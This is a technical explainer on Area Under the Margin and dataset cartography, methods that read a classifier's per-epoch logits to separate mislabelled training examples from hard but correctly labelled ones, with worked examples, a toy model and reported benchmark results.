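# Area Under the Margin and Dataset Cartography: Sorting Training Examples into Easy, Hard and Ambiguous

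## What a classifier's training record shows about single examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from a training set of labelled examples. Some labels are wrong, and some correctly labelled examples are so unusual that the classifier gets them wrong for most of its training. Area Under the Margin (AUM) and dataset cartography are two methods for telling these two kinds of example apart, or at least for narrowing down which examples to check. Both use a log of the classifier's outputs on each training example, recorded repeatedly during training. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed AUM as a way to find wrong labels in image collections. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) used a similar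 log to draw maps of language datasets.

### From a photograph to a loss

One example in the AUM paper is a photograph of a bird labelled DOG. DOG is the photograph's gold label. The term is a little misleading, because it means whatever label the dataset holds, right or wrong.

Given the photograph, the network produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. Suppose there are only three classes and that, early in training, the logits are 4 for BIRD, 1 for DOG and 0 for CAT. A function called softmax turns these logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

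$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here that gives 0.936 for BIRD, 0.047 for DOG and 0.017 for CAT. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the gold label $y$, $-\log p_y$. The loss is 3.07 with DOG as the gold label and would be 0.07 with BIRD.

Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each lowering the loss on a handful of examples. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, and a typical run has tens or hundreds of them. Swayamdipta and colleagues use the term "training dynamics" for how the network's outputs on an example change from epoch to epoch.

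The bird photograph's own contribution to those steps depends on the slope of the loss with respect to each logit, which is that class's probability, minus one if the class is the gold label. So the photograph pushes its DOG logit up with a strength of 0.953 and its BIRD logit down with a strength of 0.936. But the training set also holds many bird photographs labeled BIRD, and their updates raise the BIRD logit for anything that looks like a bird. Pleiss and colleagues describe this as a tension between the two. Early in training, the updates from the other birds have the larger effect. But the mislabeled photograph keeps pushing every epoch, and eventually the network learns some peculiarity of this image that it can link to DOG. Suppose the logits are then 2, 7 and 0. DOG now has a probability of 0.992, the loss is 0.008, and the push is almost zero because it shrinks along with the error.

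### Memorisation, and what comes before it

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network can fit thousands of wrong labels at once. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on it. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and about 10% on new images, which is what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Training took only modestly longer than with the true labels. Researchers call it memorisation when a network fits an example like this, without help from any pattern that the example shares with others.

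A network can memorise examples, but when the data contain patterns, it usually learns those first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. They also trained on sets with partly random labels, and accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted much of its training set.

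In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) corrupted between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tracked memorisation epoch by epoch. At epoch 5 the network assigned the true digit to 83–96% of the corrupted examples and the wrong label to at most 3%. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. By epoch 200 the network had fitted 96–98% of the wrong labels. With 40% of the labels corrupted, test accuracy peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and ended at 65.9%.

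Networks strongly tend to fit correct labels first and wrong ones later, but not always. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that the same two phases occur even in simple linear models, which suggests that they aren't peculiar to deep networks. However, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports networks that fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones in the first epochs. Its main task was modular arithmetic, which is very different from classifying photographs. But the task can't fully explain the reversal, because it also appeared on MNIST when each update used the whole training set. Few people train image classifiers that way, but anyone who relies on the usual order in an unusual setting should check that it holds there.

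### Why the final loss is not enough

The training log is worth keeping because a network learns general patterns before it memorises exceptions. If a photo of a bird is labelled "dog", there is a stretch of training when the network has learned what birds look like but has not yet memorised the wrong label. Its outputs differ from the label during that stretch, and most of the difference disappears once the network has memorised it.

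In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) took image networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. In the noisiest version, about 40% of those labels are wrong. After two epochs, one of these networks disagreed with the given label on 39.5% of a sample in which 39.4% of the labels were wrong, so counting disagreements gave nearly the exact error rate. After 40 epochs, it disagreed on 0.6% of the sample.

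Ranking the examples by loss works better than counting, but it also becomes less accurate as training continues. The standard measure is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly picked wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly picked right one, with 0.5 equivalent to random guessing. On the same labels, it fell from 0.98 after epoch 2 to 0.76 after epoch 40. With 20% of labels replaced at random, the final AUC was still 0.93, so the final loss is a poor guide mainly when the noise is heavy or comes from human labeling errors.

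The finished network still holds some trace of the error. Li and colleagues recover most of it by examining *where* in the network each example's update would fall, and reach an AUC of 0.965 on the noisiest human labels. Their method is considerably more complex than reading off a loss, and on those labels the plain loss from epoch 2 still does slightly better.

Epoch 2 was the right place to stop for a network already trained on images, but the digit network of Baygorrea and Gomes started from scratch and barely began to memorise before epoch 10. The useful range of epochs depends on the network, the data and the training settings, and someone with an unchecked dataset has no clean labels to find it with. Recording every epoch avoids having to choose one in advance.

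### Kinds of wrong label

Most experiments in this area start with clean data and corrupt some of the labels on purpose, so that the experimenter knows which ones are wrong. The two common methods are uniform (or symmetric) and asymmetric label noise. Under uniform noise, a corrupted label is equally likely to become any of the other classes. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a bird photograph has a 40%/9, or about 4.4%, chance of being labelled DOG, and the same chance for each of the other eight wrong classes. Some researchers draw the new label from all ten classes, including the right one, so a nominal 40% means 36% wrong labels. Under asymmetric noise, the wrong label depends on the true class. Often each class has one fixed partner, so that every corrupted BIRD label becomes AEROPLANE, for example.

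The argument about learning order assumes that wrong labels have nothing in common, which uniform noise guarantees. Mislabelled birds are then spread over nine classes, and the network has to memorise them one by one. If they are all labelled AEROPLANE, "some birds are aeroplanes" is a pattern that the network learns early. This happened when Baygorrea and Gomes moved 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit. After one epoch, the network predicted the wrong assigned label for 21% of the corrupted examples, against 0.8% under uniform noise at the same rate. Hardly any of that was memorisation. The network was predicting the next digit for part of each class, whether or not the individual label had been changed. Baygorrea and Gomes kept this kind of noise below 50%, because beyond that point the wrong label would be the majority label for its class and the correctly labelled examples would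 look like the exceptions.

Human labelling errors tend to be asymmetric, probably because people confuse similar things. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 families of five. Of the wrong human labels that Li and colleagues examined for it, 35% were for another class in the same family, compared with about 4% expected under uniform noise. Good results on uniform noise are therefore likely to overestimate how well a method will do on a dataset that people labelled. Some researchers add a third model, instance-dependent noise, in which the chance of an error depends on the individual example. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes this and asymmetric noise as the more realistic kinds.

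### Delete, relabel or study harder?

People who read training logs tend to sort examples into three informal groups. Easy examples are those the network gets right early and keeps getting right. Pleiss and colleagues give the example of a golden retriever catching a frisbee. On hard examples, the network assigns the gold label a low probability for most of training, as it might for a dog of an uncommon breed. Ambiguous examples are those the network gets right in one epoch and wrong in the next. A dog photographed from behind in heavy snow might be one. Swayamdipta and colleagues stress that these groups are relative to a model, since they found that an example can move to a different group when the architecture changes.

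The bird labelled DOG and the dog of an uncommon breed are both hard examples, so a single score for how badly the network fits each example ranks them close together. But they call for different treatment. The bird's label is wrong, so it makes sense to delete the picture or relabel it BIRD. The dog is correctly labelled and probably valuable, since the network may have few other pictures from which to learn that breed, so it makes sense to keep it or even give it extra weight.

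In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues argue that measures based on training logs give similar scores to mislabelled, rare and complex examples. When they flipped 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the network learned a large share of the mislabelled examples at the same time as correctly labelled ones. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) object to treating difficulty as one-dimensional, for similar reasons.

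Even when a photograph of a bird is mislabelled, deleting it discards an image that could still be useful for training. Relabelling it with the network's preferred class keeps it in the training set, provided that class is the correct one.

### Earlier ways of reading the log

Three lines of work had been using training logs before 2020, and each leaned towards a different answer.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events, in which the network classifies an example correctly at one presentation and incorrectly at the next. In MNIST, 91.7% of the training examples had no forgetting events in any of five runs, compared with 31.3% in the harder CIFAR-10. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were changed at random, the mislabelled examples were among the most forgotten, and all of them were forgotten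 at least once.

The same team then discarded examples and retrained. They could drop the 30% of CIFAR-10 that the network forgot least with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas accuracy fell quickly when they dropped examples at random. They also ranked the examples by how often the network forgot them and removed blocks of 5,000. Removing a more frequently forgotten block hurt accuracy more, except at the very end of the ranking, where the damage began to shrink. Toneva and colleagues suspected outliers and wrong labels there. If so, the most useful examples sit next to harmful ones in the ranking, and a cut meant to remove the harmful ones will also discard useful ones if it is slightly too large.

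Loss-based filters treat a high loss early in training as a sign that the label is probably wrong. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) fitted two overlapping curves to the losses of all training examples after each epoch, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. They used beta distributions, which can be heavily skewed, as the losses of correctly labelled examples are. The fitted curves give each example a probability of being mislabelled. They kept every example, but the higher this probability, the more they shifted the training target from the gold label towards the network's own prediction, in effect gradually relabelling the example. The approach needs no clean data, but a rare, correctly labelled example also has a high loss early on, so its loss doesn't distinguish it from a mislabelled one.

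Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum (2017), in *Active Bias*, addressed conflicting advice about which training examples to favour. Some advised favouring easy examples, which helps when the data are noisy, while others advised favouring hard ones, which speeds up training when the data are clean. People often don't know which kind of data they have. Chang and colleagues therefore favoured examples whose gold-label probability had varied most over training so far. They reasoned that the network has little left to learn from an example it always gets right, and that one it always gets wrong may be a mistake. Across six image and text datasets, this and a related weighting cut the error on new data by between 1% and 18%.

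Both 2020 methods reuse measurements from earlier work. AUM averages over epochs the gap between the gold label's logit and the largest other logit. Toneva and colleagues had already defined that gap, but used it only to check that their count of forgetting events made sense. Dataset cartography uses the average and the spread of the gold label's probability. Chang and colleagues had computed both to steer training as it ran, and Swayamdipta and colleagues computed them over a whole run to describe the dataset.

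## How the margin is measured and averaged over training

AUM starts from a subtraction. At epoch $t$, the margin of an example $x$ with gold label $y$ is the gold label's logit minus the largest logit of any other class:

$$M^{(t)}(x, y) = z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)$$

The margin is positive when the network predicts the gold label and negative when it predicts another class. Early in training, the bird photograph labelled DOG had logits of 4 for BIRD, 1 for DOG and 0 for CAT, so its margin was 1 − 4 = −3. After the network had memorised the label, the logits were 2, 7 and 0, and the margin was 7 − 2 = 5.

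AUM is the mean of the margins over the $T$ recorded epochs:

$$\mathrm{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M^{(t)}(x, y)$$

The name comes from a graph in which each class's logit is a line running across the epochs. The margins add up to the area between the gold label's line and the highest of the other lines, counted as negative wherever the gold label's line is lower. Dividing this area by $T$ gives the average margin. Pleiss and colleagues drew this graph for three groups of CIFAR-10 photographs labelled DOG, averaging 50 photographs in each group. For both easy and hard dogs, the DOG line rises above all the others, and the area is larger for the easy dogs. For birds mislabelled as dogs, the BIRD line stays far above the DOG line through most of training.

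### Three examples over five epochs

The table gives invented logits for three photographs labelled DOG. Each cell lists the logits for DOG, BIRD and CAT, in that order, then the margin.

| Epoch | Golden retriever | Dog of an uncommon breed | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 1 → **1** | 0, 0, 1 → **−1** | 0, 1, 0 → **−1** |
| 2 | 4, 0, 1 → **3** | 2, 0, 1 → **1** | 0, 4, 0 → **−4** |
| 3 | 5, −1, 1 → **4** | 1, 0, 2 → **−1** | 1, 4, 0 → **−3** |
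| 4 | 6, −1, 1 → **5** | 3, 0, 2 → **1** | 2, 4, 0 → **−2** |
| 5 | 6, −1, 1 → **5** | 4, 0, 1 → **3** | 4, 3, 0 → **1** |
| AUM | **3.6** | **0.6** | **−1.8** |

At epoch 1 the uncommon dog and the bird have the same margin. By epoch 5 the network fits all three labels. Most of the difference between the uncommon dog and the bird comes from the epochs in between, when the network's prediction for the dog fluctuates and its prediction for the bird still differs from the label.

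Real examples follow roughly this pattern. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares how often a network's predictions match the gold labels over training. It reports steady agreement for most easy examples, a mixture for hard but correct ones, and persistent disagreement for most mislabelled ones. It also shows that entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes, can stay high both for a mislabelled picture of a skin lesion and for a correctly labelled one that is hard to classify, so the comparison has to involve the label.

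Pleiss and colleagues hypothesize that, at any given epoch, a mislabelled example will on average have a smaller margin than a correctly labelled one. An anonymous reviewer asked whether this holds in general or just for the dogs in the graph. The paper's best answer is a pair of histograms for datasets with 40% uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, AUMs ran from about −4 to 2, and most of the negative ones belonged to mislabelled examples. On CIFAR-100, they ran from about −7 to 5, and up to 40% of the correctly labelled examples were negative too. Mislabelled examples therefore tend to have lower AUMs on both datasets, but zero is a poor threshold on CIFAR-100, probably because the margin there compares the gold label with the strongest of 99 other classes instead of nine.

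The theoretical basis for choosing the margin over another score is weaker than the paper suggests. Pleiss and colleagues cite work that links large margins to good performance on new data, but another reviewer commented that the mathematical guarantees in that work are too loose to be meaningful for real networks. This objection doesn't affect the practical reasons for using the margin, which are that it takes little computation and gives every example its own value.

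### Why a wrong label lowers the margin

In vector form, the slope of the loss is the predicted probabilities $p$ minus the one-hot label $e_y$, which has a one for the gold label and zeros elsewhere:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - e_y$$

Training moves against the slope of the loss, so if it could adjust the logits directly, one step of size $\eta$ on an example would change its margin by $\eta(1 - p_y + p_j)$, where $j$ is the strongest rival class. For the bird photograph at its early logits, this change is $\eta(1 - 0.047 + 0.936) = 1.889\eta$. The expression is never negative, so an example's own updates raise its margin whether or not the label is right. Other examples must therefore be what keeps a mislabelled example's margin far below zero.

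It reaches the photograph through the weights, which all photographs share. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, worked out how much one update on an example $u$ changes the network's output for a different example $o$. For small steps, the change in the logits is approximately

$$z^{(t+1)}(x_o) - z^{(t)}(x_o) \approx \eta \, K^{(t)}(x_o, x_u)\,\bigl(e_{y_u} - p^{(t)}(x_u)\bigr)$$

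The last factor is the error on $u$. The matrix $K$ measures how similar the two examples are as the network currently represents them. A photograph of a lorry has almost no effect on the bird's logits, because $K$ is small. A photograph of another bird has a large effect, and if it is labelled BIRD, it raises the BIRD logit.

Early in training, the network is wrong about nearly everything, so each correctly labelled image of a similar bird produces an update about as large as the mislabelled bird's, and together these updates easily outweigh it. They shrink as the network learns to recognise birds, while the mislabelled bird's update stays large and gradually comes to outweigh them.

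A toy model with two classes shows the delay. It is trained on ten photographs of birds, nine labelled BIRD and one labelled DOG. For photograph $i$, the BIRD logit minus the DOG logit is $u + v_i$. The weight $u$ is shared by all the photographs and represents what birds have in common, while $v_i$ is used only for photograph $i$ and represents its peculiarities. All weights start at zero, and each epoch takes one gradient step of size 0.5 on the summed loss of all ten photographs.

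In the first epoch, nine updates raise $u$ and one lowers it, all by the same amount, so $u$ jumps to 2.0. The mislabelled bird's private weight has moved only to −0.25, so its margin is −1.75. The nine correct birds now have margins of 2.25 and small errors, and their combined effect on $u$ almost exactly cancels the mislabelled bird's. After this $u$ hardly moves, reaching 2.18 by epoch 7. The mislabelled bird's margin rises because its private weight goes from −0.25 to −2.31. Over the seven epochs that margin is −1.75, −1.33, −0.95, −0.61, −0.33, −0.09 and 0.12. The network has memorised the label at epoch 7, but the AUM is −0.70, compared with 2.45 for each correct bird. With more correct birds, the margin would fall further at the start and take longer to recover.

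We can now add a correctly labelled photograph of a dog that has nothing in common with the other photographs. The model can learn it only through its private weight, and its margin climbs slowly from 0.25 to 1.24, for an AUM of 0.79. This illustrates the argument for AUM. No similar examples help raise the rare dog's margin, but none push it down either, so its AUM falls between those of the easy examples and the mislabelled one.

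The toy model makes the method look more reliable than it is, though. A correctly labelled dog of an uncommon breed may well look like a cat, and then updates from correctly labelled cats lower its margin, just as updates from the other birds lower the mislabelled bird's margin. Because similar-looking examples lower the margin in both cases, the margin can't show whether the label is wrong.

The proof in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* follows the same course as the toy model. In its linear classifier, correctly labelled examples dominate the early updates, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true class, even for mislabelled examples. Then the correct examples' contributions shrink, progress stops, and the classifier eventually fits every wrong label. Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks on synthetic data with three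 classes. For hard examples, the predictions first moved towards the true class probabilities and then turned towards the gold label. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) also attributes low AUMs to conflicting updates.

This assumes that similar examples mostly have the right label. Suppose that 40% of all birds are labelled DOG and the rest are labelled BIRD. Pleiss and colleagues expect the network to give every bird a probability of about 60% for BIRD and 40% for DOG. A 60:40 split is a logit gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$, so before any memorisation a correctly labelled bird has a margin of about 0.4 and a mislabelled one about −0.4. The correctly labelled birds still have higher margins, but the difference is very small.

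### What averaging adds

A margin from one epoch is noisy because it depends on which examples the network saw last and how the training program happened to crop the picture. Pleiss and colleagues plot the margins of one correct and one mislabelled CIFAR-10 photograph through training, and the two lines cross several times. The running averages of the same margins separate after the first few epochs and stay apart. The plot covers only one pair of photographs, and a reviewer asked for a more detailed comparison between AUM and the plain margin.

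The appendix has better evidence, from six image networks that Pleiss and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise. Four were ResNets with 14 to 110 layers, and two were DenseNets, which connect their layers differently. They ranked the training examples with each network and compared the rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Score used for the ranking | Correlation stated in the text | Range plotted for pairs of networks |
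|---|---|---|
| AUM | above 98% | 0.97–0.98 |
| Margin without averaging | about 75% | 0.74–0.82 |
| Training loss | about 75% | 0.74–0.82 |
| Validation loss | about 40% | 0.31–0.60 |

The stated figure for AUM is slightly higher than the plotted values, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. In the middle rows, the margin without averaging was no more consistent than the training loss. This is expected, because with two classes the loss at any one epoch is $\log(1 + e^{-M})$ and ranks examples exactly as the margin $M$ does. The jump from about 75% to 98% therefore came from averaging. Pleiss and colleagues didn't include an averaged loss in the comparison, and it might have done about as well.

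High agreement is also easier to reach on data this noisy. If two networks' rankings shared only the same bottom 40% of examples and were otherwise random, they would still correlate at 0.72. A correlation of 0.98 requires much more agreement than that, but the figure could be lower on a dataset with few wrong labels. Two rankings can also agree and both be wrong. Stability across repeated runs of one network is a separate question, covered later with the choice of threshold.

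Averaging also preserves the network's disagreement with wrong labels from before it memorised them. Li and colleagues computed a related margin from the finished network, using the features that feed its last layer. Once the network had fitted the wrong labels, a negative margin picked out at most 7% of them. Scores that sum over saved checkpoints do better. TracIn, for example, adds up how much a training update on an example would reduce that example's loss at each checkpoint. Over 22 noisy settings, it reached a mean AUC of 0.935. Apart from Li and colleagues' own method, the scores that use only the final network reached between 0.73 and 0.89.

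*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) describes the saved epochs as an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. Other detectors train several models on different samples of the data. AUM gets its ensemble from a single training run, which takes less compute, but the models from successive epochs resemble each other far more than separately trained models do.

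Ren and colleagues also found averaging useful, while trying to produce better labels for training a second network. When they tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the predictions for a hard example fluctuated so much that they could see no path in them. They recommend a moving average of the predictions, which reveals the early move towards the true class. This independently supports averaging, though not the margin in particular.

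### Choices that change the number

The formula does not specify which epochs to average over, and the choice matters. Training usually starts with a large step size, or learning rate, which is reduced later. Pleiss and colleagues' standard schedule for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR lasts 300 epochs and cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 150 and 225. They compute AUM from the first 150 epochs only, because after the first cut the network settles and memorises the difficult and mislabelled examples.

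Epochs after memorisation add nearly the same amount to every example's total margin, so including them in the average shrinks the differences between AUMs. If training with the invented logits had continued for five more epochs, with a margin of 5 for both the uncommon dog and the bird in each, their AUMs would rise to 2.8 and 1.6. The bird's AUM would no longer be negative, and the gap between the two would fall from 2.4 to 1.2.

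The first learning-rate reduction comes halfway through the CIFAR schedule but a third of the way through those for WebVision50, a set of photographs collected by web search (epoch 60 of 180), and ImageNet (epoch 30 of 90). Many current schedules lower the learning rate smoothly, so they have no distinct first reduction. The documentation for peerannot, a public Python library for datasets with labels from several people that includes a version of AUM, recommends stopping at the first reduction or before half of the training epochs. For a smooth schedule, only the halfway limit is usable, and it is a rule of thumb.

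When computing AUMs for CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, Pleiss and colleagues cut the batch size, the number of examples used in each update, from 256 to 64. They kept 256 for the larger datasets. Smaller batches make the updates more erratic, and they found that this reduced memorisation and made AUM separate the examples more clearly, though they give no figures for how large the effect was. Computing AUMs from an ordinary training run with its usual batch size is therefore a slightly different procedure from the one used for the CIFAR results.

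Data augmentation makes small random changes to each image every time the network trains on it, in this case flips and crops. It helps, but AUM works without it. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, removing the examples that AUM flagged cut the test error by 31 percentage points both with augmentation (from 43% to 12%) and without it (from 51% to 20%).

The loss function also affects how well AUM separates mislabelled examples from correct ones. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) replaced 10% of the labels in CIFAR-100 with wrong ones and found that, with cross-entropy, the AUMs of the two groups were distinct but overlapped moderately. It also tested two losses meant to limit the influence of bad labels. With one of them, the mislabelled examples had consistently very negative AUMs and the groups separated most clearly. The toy model suggests why this could happen. If the loss stops producing a gradient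 for an example whose label the network gives a very low probability, the private weight never grows and the margin never recovers.

The program can record the logits either during training, when it computes them anyway to update the weights, or in a separate pass over the whole training set at the end of each epoch. Pleiss and colleagues describe their method as logging the logits during training. The peerannot documentation describes the same approach, in which the function that carries out one optimisation step returns the logits along with the labels and the index of each example. This adds almost no computation, but examples in the same epoch get their scores from slightly different versions of the network, and from randomly altered images if the run uses augmentation. Most of this variation should average out, since the order and the alterations change every epoch. Recording during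 training also has a small advantage, because the program computes the logits just before the example's own update. By then, the network has usually had a full round of updates from other examples since it last trained on this one, and those updates are what expose a wrong label.

AUM depends on the network's architecture and starting weights, as Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2022) note in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin*. A network already trained on other data can also be used, but any bias it has will carry over into the AUMs.

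### Logits, probabilities and scale

Logits have no fixed scale. If a network doubles all its logits, from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0, it makes the same prediction, but the margin of the bird labelled DOG goes from −3 to −6. The size of the logits depends on the number of classes, the length of training and how strongly training penalises large weights, among other things. An AUM of −2 could therefore be among the lowest values in one dataset and unremarkable in another, as the different ranges for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggest. AUMs are comparable within one training run on one dataset, but across runs it is safer to compare rankings, as Pleiss and colleagues did with their six networks. They also set the threshold separately for each dataset, using training examples assigned to a made-up class.

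Logits tend to grow during training, so later epochs often contribute more to the average margin than earlier ones.

Lefort and colleagues reduce these problems by applying softmax to the logits and taking the margin between the resulting probabilities, so each epoch contributes a number between −1 and 1. However, this makes strong disagreements hard to tell apart. With three classes, a logit margin of −4 becomes about −0.95 if the two lower logits are equal, and a margin of −8 becomes about −1.00.

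Chibane and colleagues also calibrate the probabilities, which means adjusting them so that a class with a predicted probability of 80% is correct about 80% of the time. This puts the outputs of different models on similar scales. Calibration works for scores based on probabilities, such as their version of AUM, but they point out that it makes no sense for raw logits.

Lefort and colleagues also subtract the second-largest probability overall, whereas Pleiss and colleagues subtract the largest among the *other* classes. The subtracted values are the same when the network predicts the gold label, but can differ widely when it doesn't. The bird labelled DOG had early probabilities of 0.936 for BIRD, 0.047 for DOG and 0.017 for CAT. Pleiss and colleagues' subtraction gives a probability margin of 0.047 − 0.936 = −0.889. Lefort and colleagues' gives 0.047 − 0.047 = 0, because DOG itself has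 the second-largest probability. Lefort and colleagues chose this form for its theoretical properties, particularly when a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the top few. But it could hide many wrong labels when people confuse similar classes, since the gold label will then often have the second-largest probability.

The peerannot library uses Lefort and colleagues' form by default and offers the original margin as an option. Readers comparing published AUM results need to know which version each result uses.

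In the original paper, Pleiss and colleagues mistakenly write that they reduced the error on CIFAR-100 by "removing high AUM data", and their appendix uses "high AUM" for removed examples three more times. By their own definition, and in the procedure they describe, the removed examples have *low* AUMs.

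## Finding mislabelled examples with a made-up class

AUM ranks training examples from most to least suspicious, but the ranking doesn't show where the wrong labels end. Someone with 50,000 ranked photographs still has to decide whether to discard the lowest 500 or the lowest 10,000. No single AUM cutoff works for every dataset, because the range of AUMs varies between datasets. With a set of trusted labels, one could discard different numbers of examples, retrain each time, and choose the number that gives the lowest error on the trusted set. But that takes many training runs, and people with noisy data often have no trusted labels.

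When Pleiss and colleagues gave wrong labels to 40% of CIFAR-10, the distribution of AUMs had two peaks, with a visible gap where a threshold could go. The five real datasets they plotted each had only one peak, so fitting two curves to the scores, as Arazo and colleagues did with losses, may not separate mislabelled examples from the rest well. Pleiss and colleagues instead give some examples labels that are certainly wrong and see how low their AUMs are.

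### The procedure

Take 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in ten classes. Pleiss and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Pick $N/(c+1)$ training examples at random, where $N$ is the number of examples and $c$ the number of classes. Here that is 45,000/11, or about 4,090.
2. Label them all as class $c+1$, which doesn't exist, and add an eleventh output to the network for it. These are the threshold samples. The other 40,910 photographs keep their gold labels.
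3. Train on everything until the first reduction in the learning rate, and compute every example's AUM. For a threshold sample, the made-up class counts as the gold label.
4. Find the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs. About 41 of the 4,090 lie above it.
5. Flag every one of the other 40,910 photographs whose AUM is at or below that value.
6. Repeat with a new network and different threshold samples, to get a verdict on the 4,090 photographs that the first run used up.

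Assigning $N/(c+1)$ examples to the made-up class makes it as common as the average real class. Two runs that each stop halfway take about as much compute as one normal training run, and less on ImageNet, where the learning rate first drops after a third of the schedule. The user then discards the flagged examples and trains a final network from scratch. In their tests, Pleiss and colleagues shrink the batch size in proportion to the data they remove, so that the final network gets the same number of updates.

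The 99th percentile is a rule of thumb. A high percentile is meant to catch nearly all examples that behave like threshold samples, and stopping short of the maximum keeps a single odd photograph from setting the threshold. On CIFAR-100, though, only four or five of the roughly 445 threshold samples lie above the cut. Pleiss and colleagues report that using the 90th percentile instead changes the final error little.

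### Why the class has to be new

Giving some photographs a random label from the ten real classes is an imperfect way to plant errors, because some of the photographs are already mislabelled and a random label will occasionally correct one. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and each planted label is drawn at random from the nine classes other than the current one. A mislabelled photograph then has a one in nine chance of getting its true label, so on average 0.4/9, or 4.4%, of the planted labels are right.

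The threshold is the 99th percentile of the planted examples' AUMs, so it can be too high if some of those examples are given correct labels by chance. If correct labels have the highest AUMs, the threshold falls among these accidentally correct examples, above about three quarters of them. The procedure would then flag roughly three quarters of all the correct labels in the dataset. Using a made-up class prevents this because it can't be the right label for any photograph.

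Pleiss and colleagues' second reason is that the extra class barely interferes with the real task. Random labels from the real classes would add noise to the distinctions the network is trying to learn. Threshold samples do take photographs away from the real classes, about 9% with ten classes and 1% with 100.

Planted labels from the real classes can work if the method doesn't rely on an extreme percentile. In *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) copy some of the training images, flip or crop the copies slightly, and give each copy a random label different from the original image's label. They prove that at least $1 - 1/c$ of these new labels are wrong, where $c$ is the number of classes, as long as the original noise rate is below $1 - 1/c$. With ten classes, at least 90% of the new labels are guaranteed to be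 wrong if the noise rate is below 90%.

Their method then records only whether each margin is positive or negative at each epoch, and trains a second network to sort the resulting sequences into two clusters. The "wrong" cluster starts from the average of the planted examples, which a few accidental corrections hardly change. The originals stay in the training set with their own labels, so one run covers all of them. However, the method also needs a second network with its own settings, whereas the made-up class needs one extra output.

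### Tests with planted errors

Pleiss and colleagues first tested the procedure with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (95,000 small photographs in 200 classes), all with uniform label noise. They compared AUM with three other detectors. Two apply Arazo and colleagues' curve fitting to the losses from the last epoch and flag the examples that belong to the high-loss curve. One of these uses beta curves and the other uses Gaussian curves. The third detector, INCV, repeatedly trains on part of the data and checks the labels of the rest.

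The experiments measured precision, the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong labels that the method flags. AUM usually scored highest on both, and both its scores stayed at 90% or higher in the noisier settings. All the detectors performed worst on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at low noise.

Precision is lower when fewer labels are wrong, partly because there are fewer errors to find and more correct labels to flag by mistake. A detector that catches 90% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 4% of correct ones has a precision of 94% when 40% of the labels are wrong, but only 71% when 10% are. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* reran AUM with threshold samples on CIFAR-100 and found the same trend in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. F1 was 0.745 at 10% noise, 0.864 at 20%, 0.902 at 30% and 0.920 at 40%. Some of the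 false alarms may have been real errors, since CIFAR-100 has labelling errors of its own and the experiment counts those labels as correct.

The same paper tested confident learning, which trains several networks, each on part of the data, and compares each network's predictions for the examples it wasn't trained on with their labels. With the usual cross-entropy loss, its F1 was 0.503 at 10% noise and 0.712 at 40%, well below AUM. The difference in scores isn't due to the choice of detector alone, because the setups also differed. Confident learning used a larger network, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for ten epochs, and ran in about ten minutes, while each AUM test took two and a half hours.

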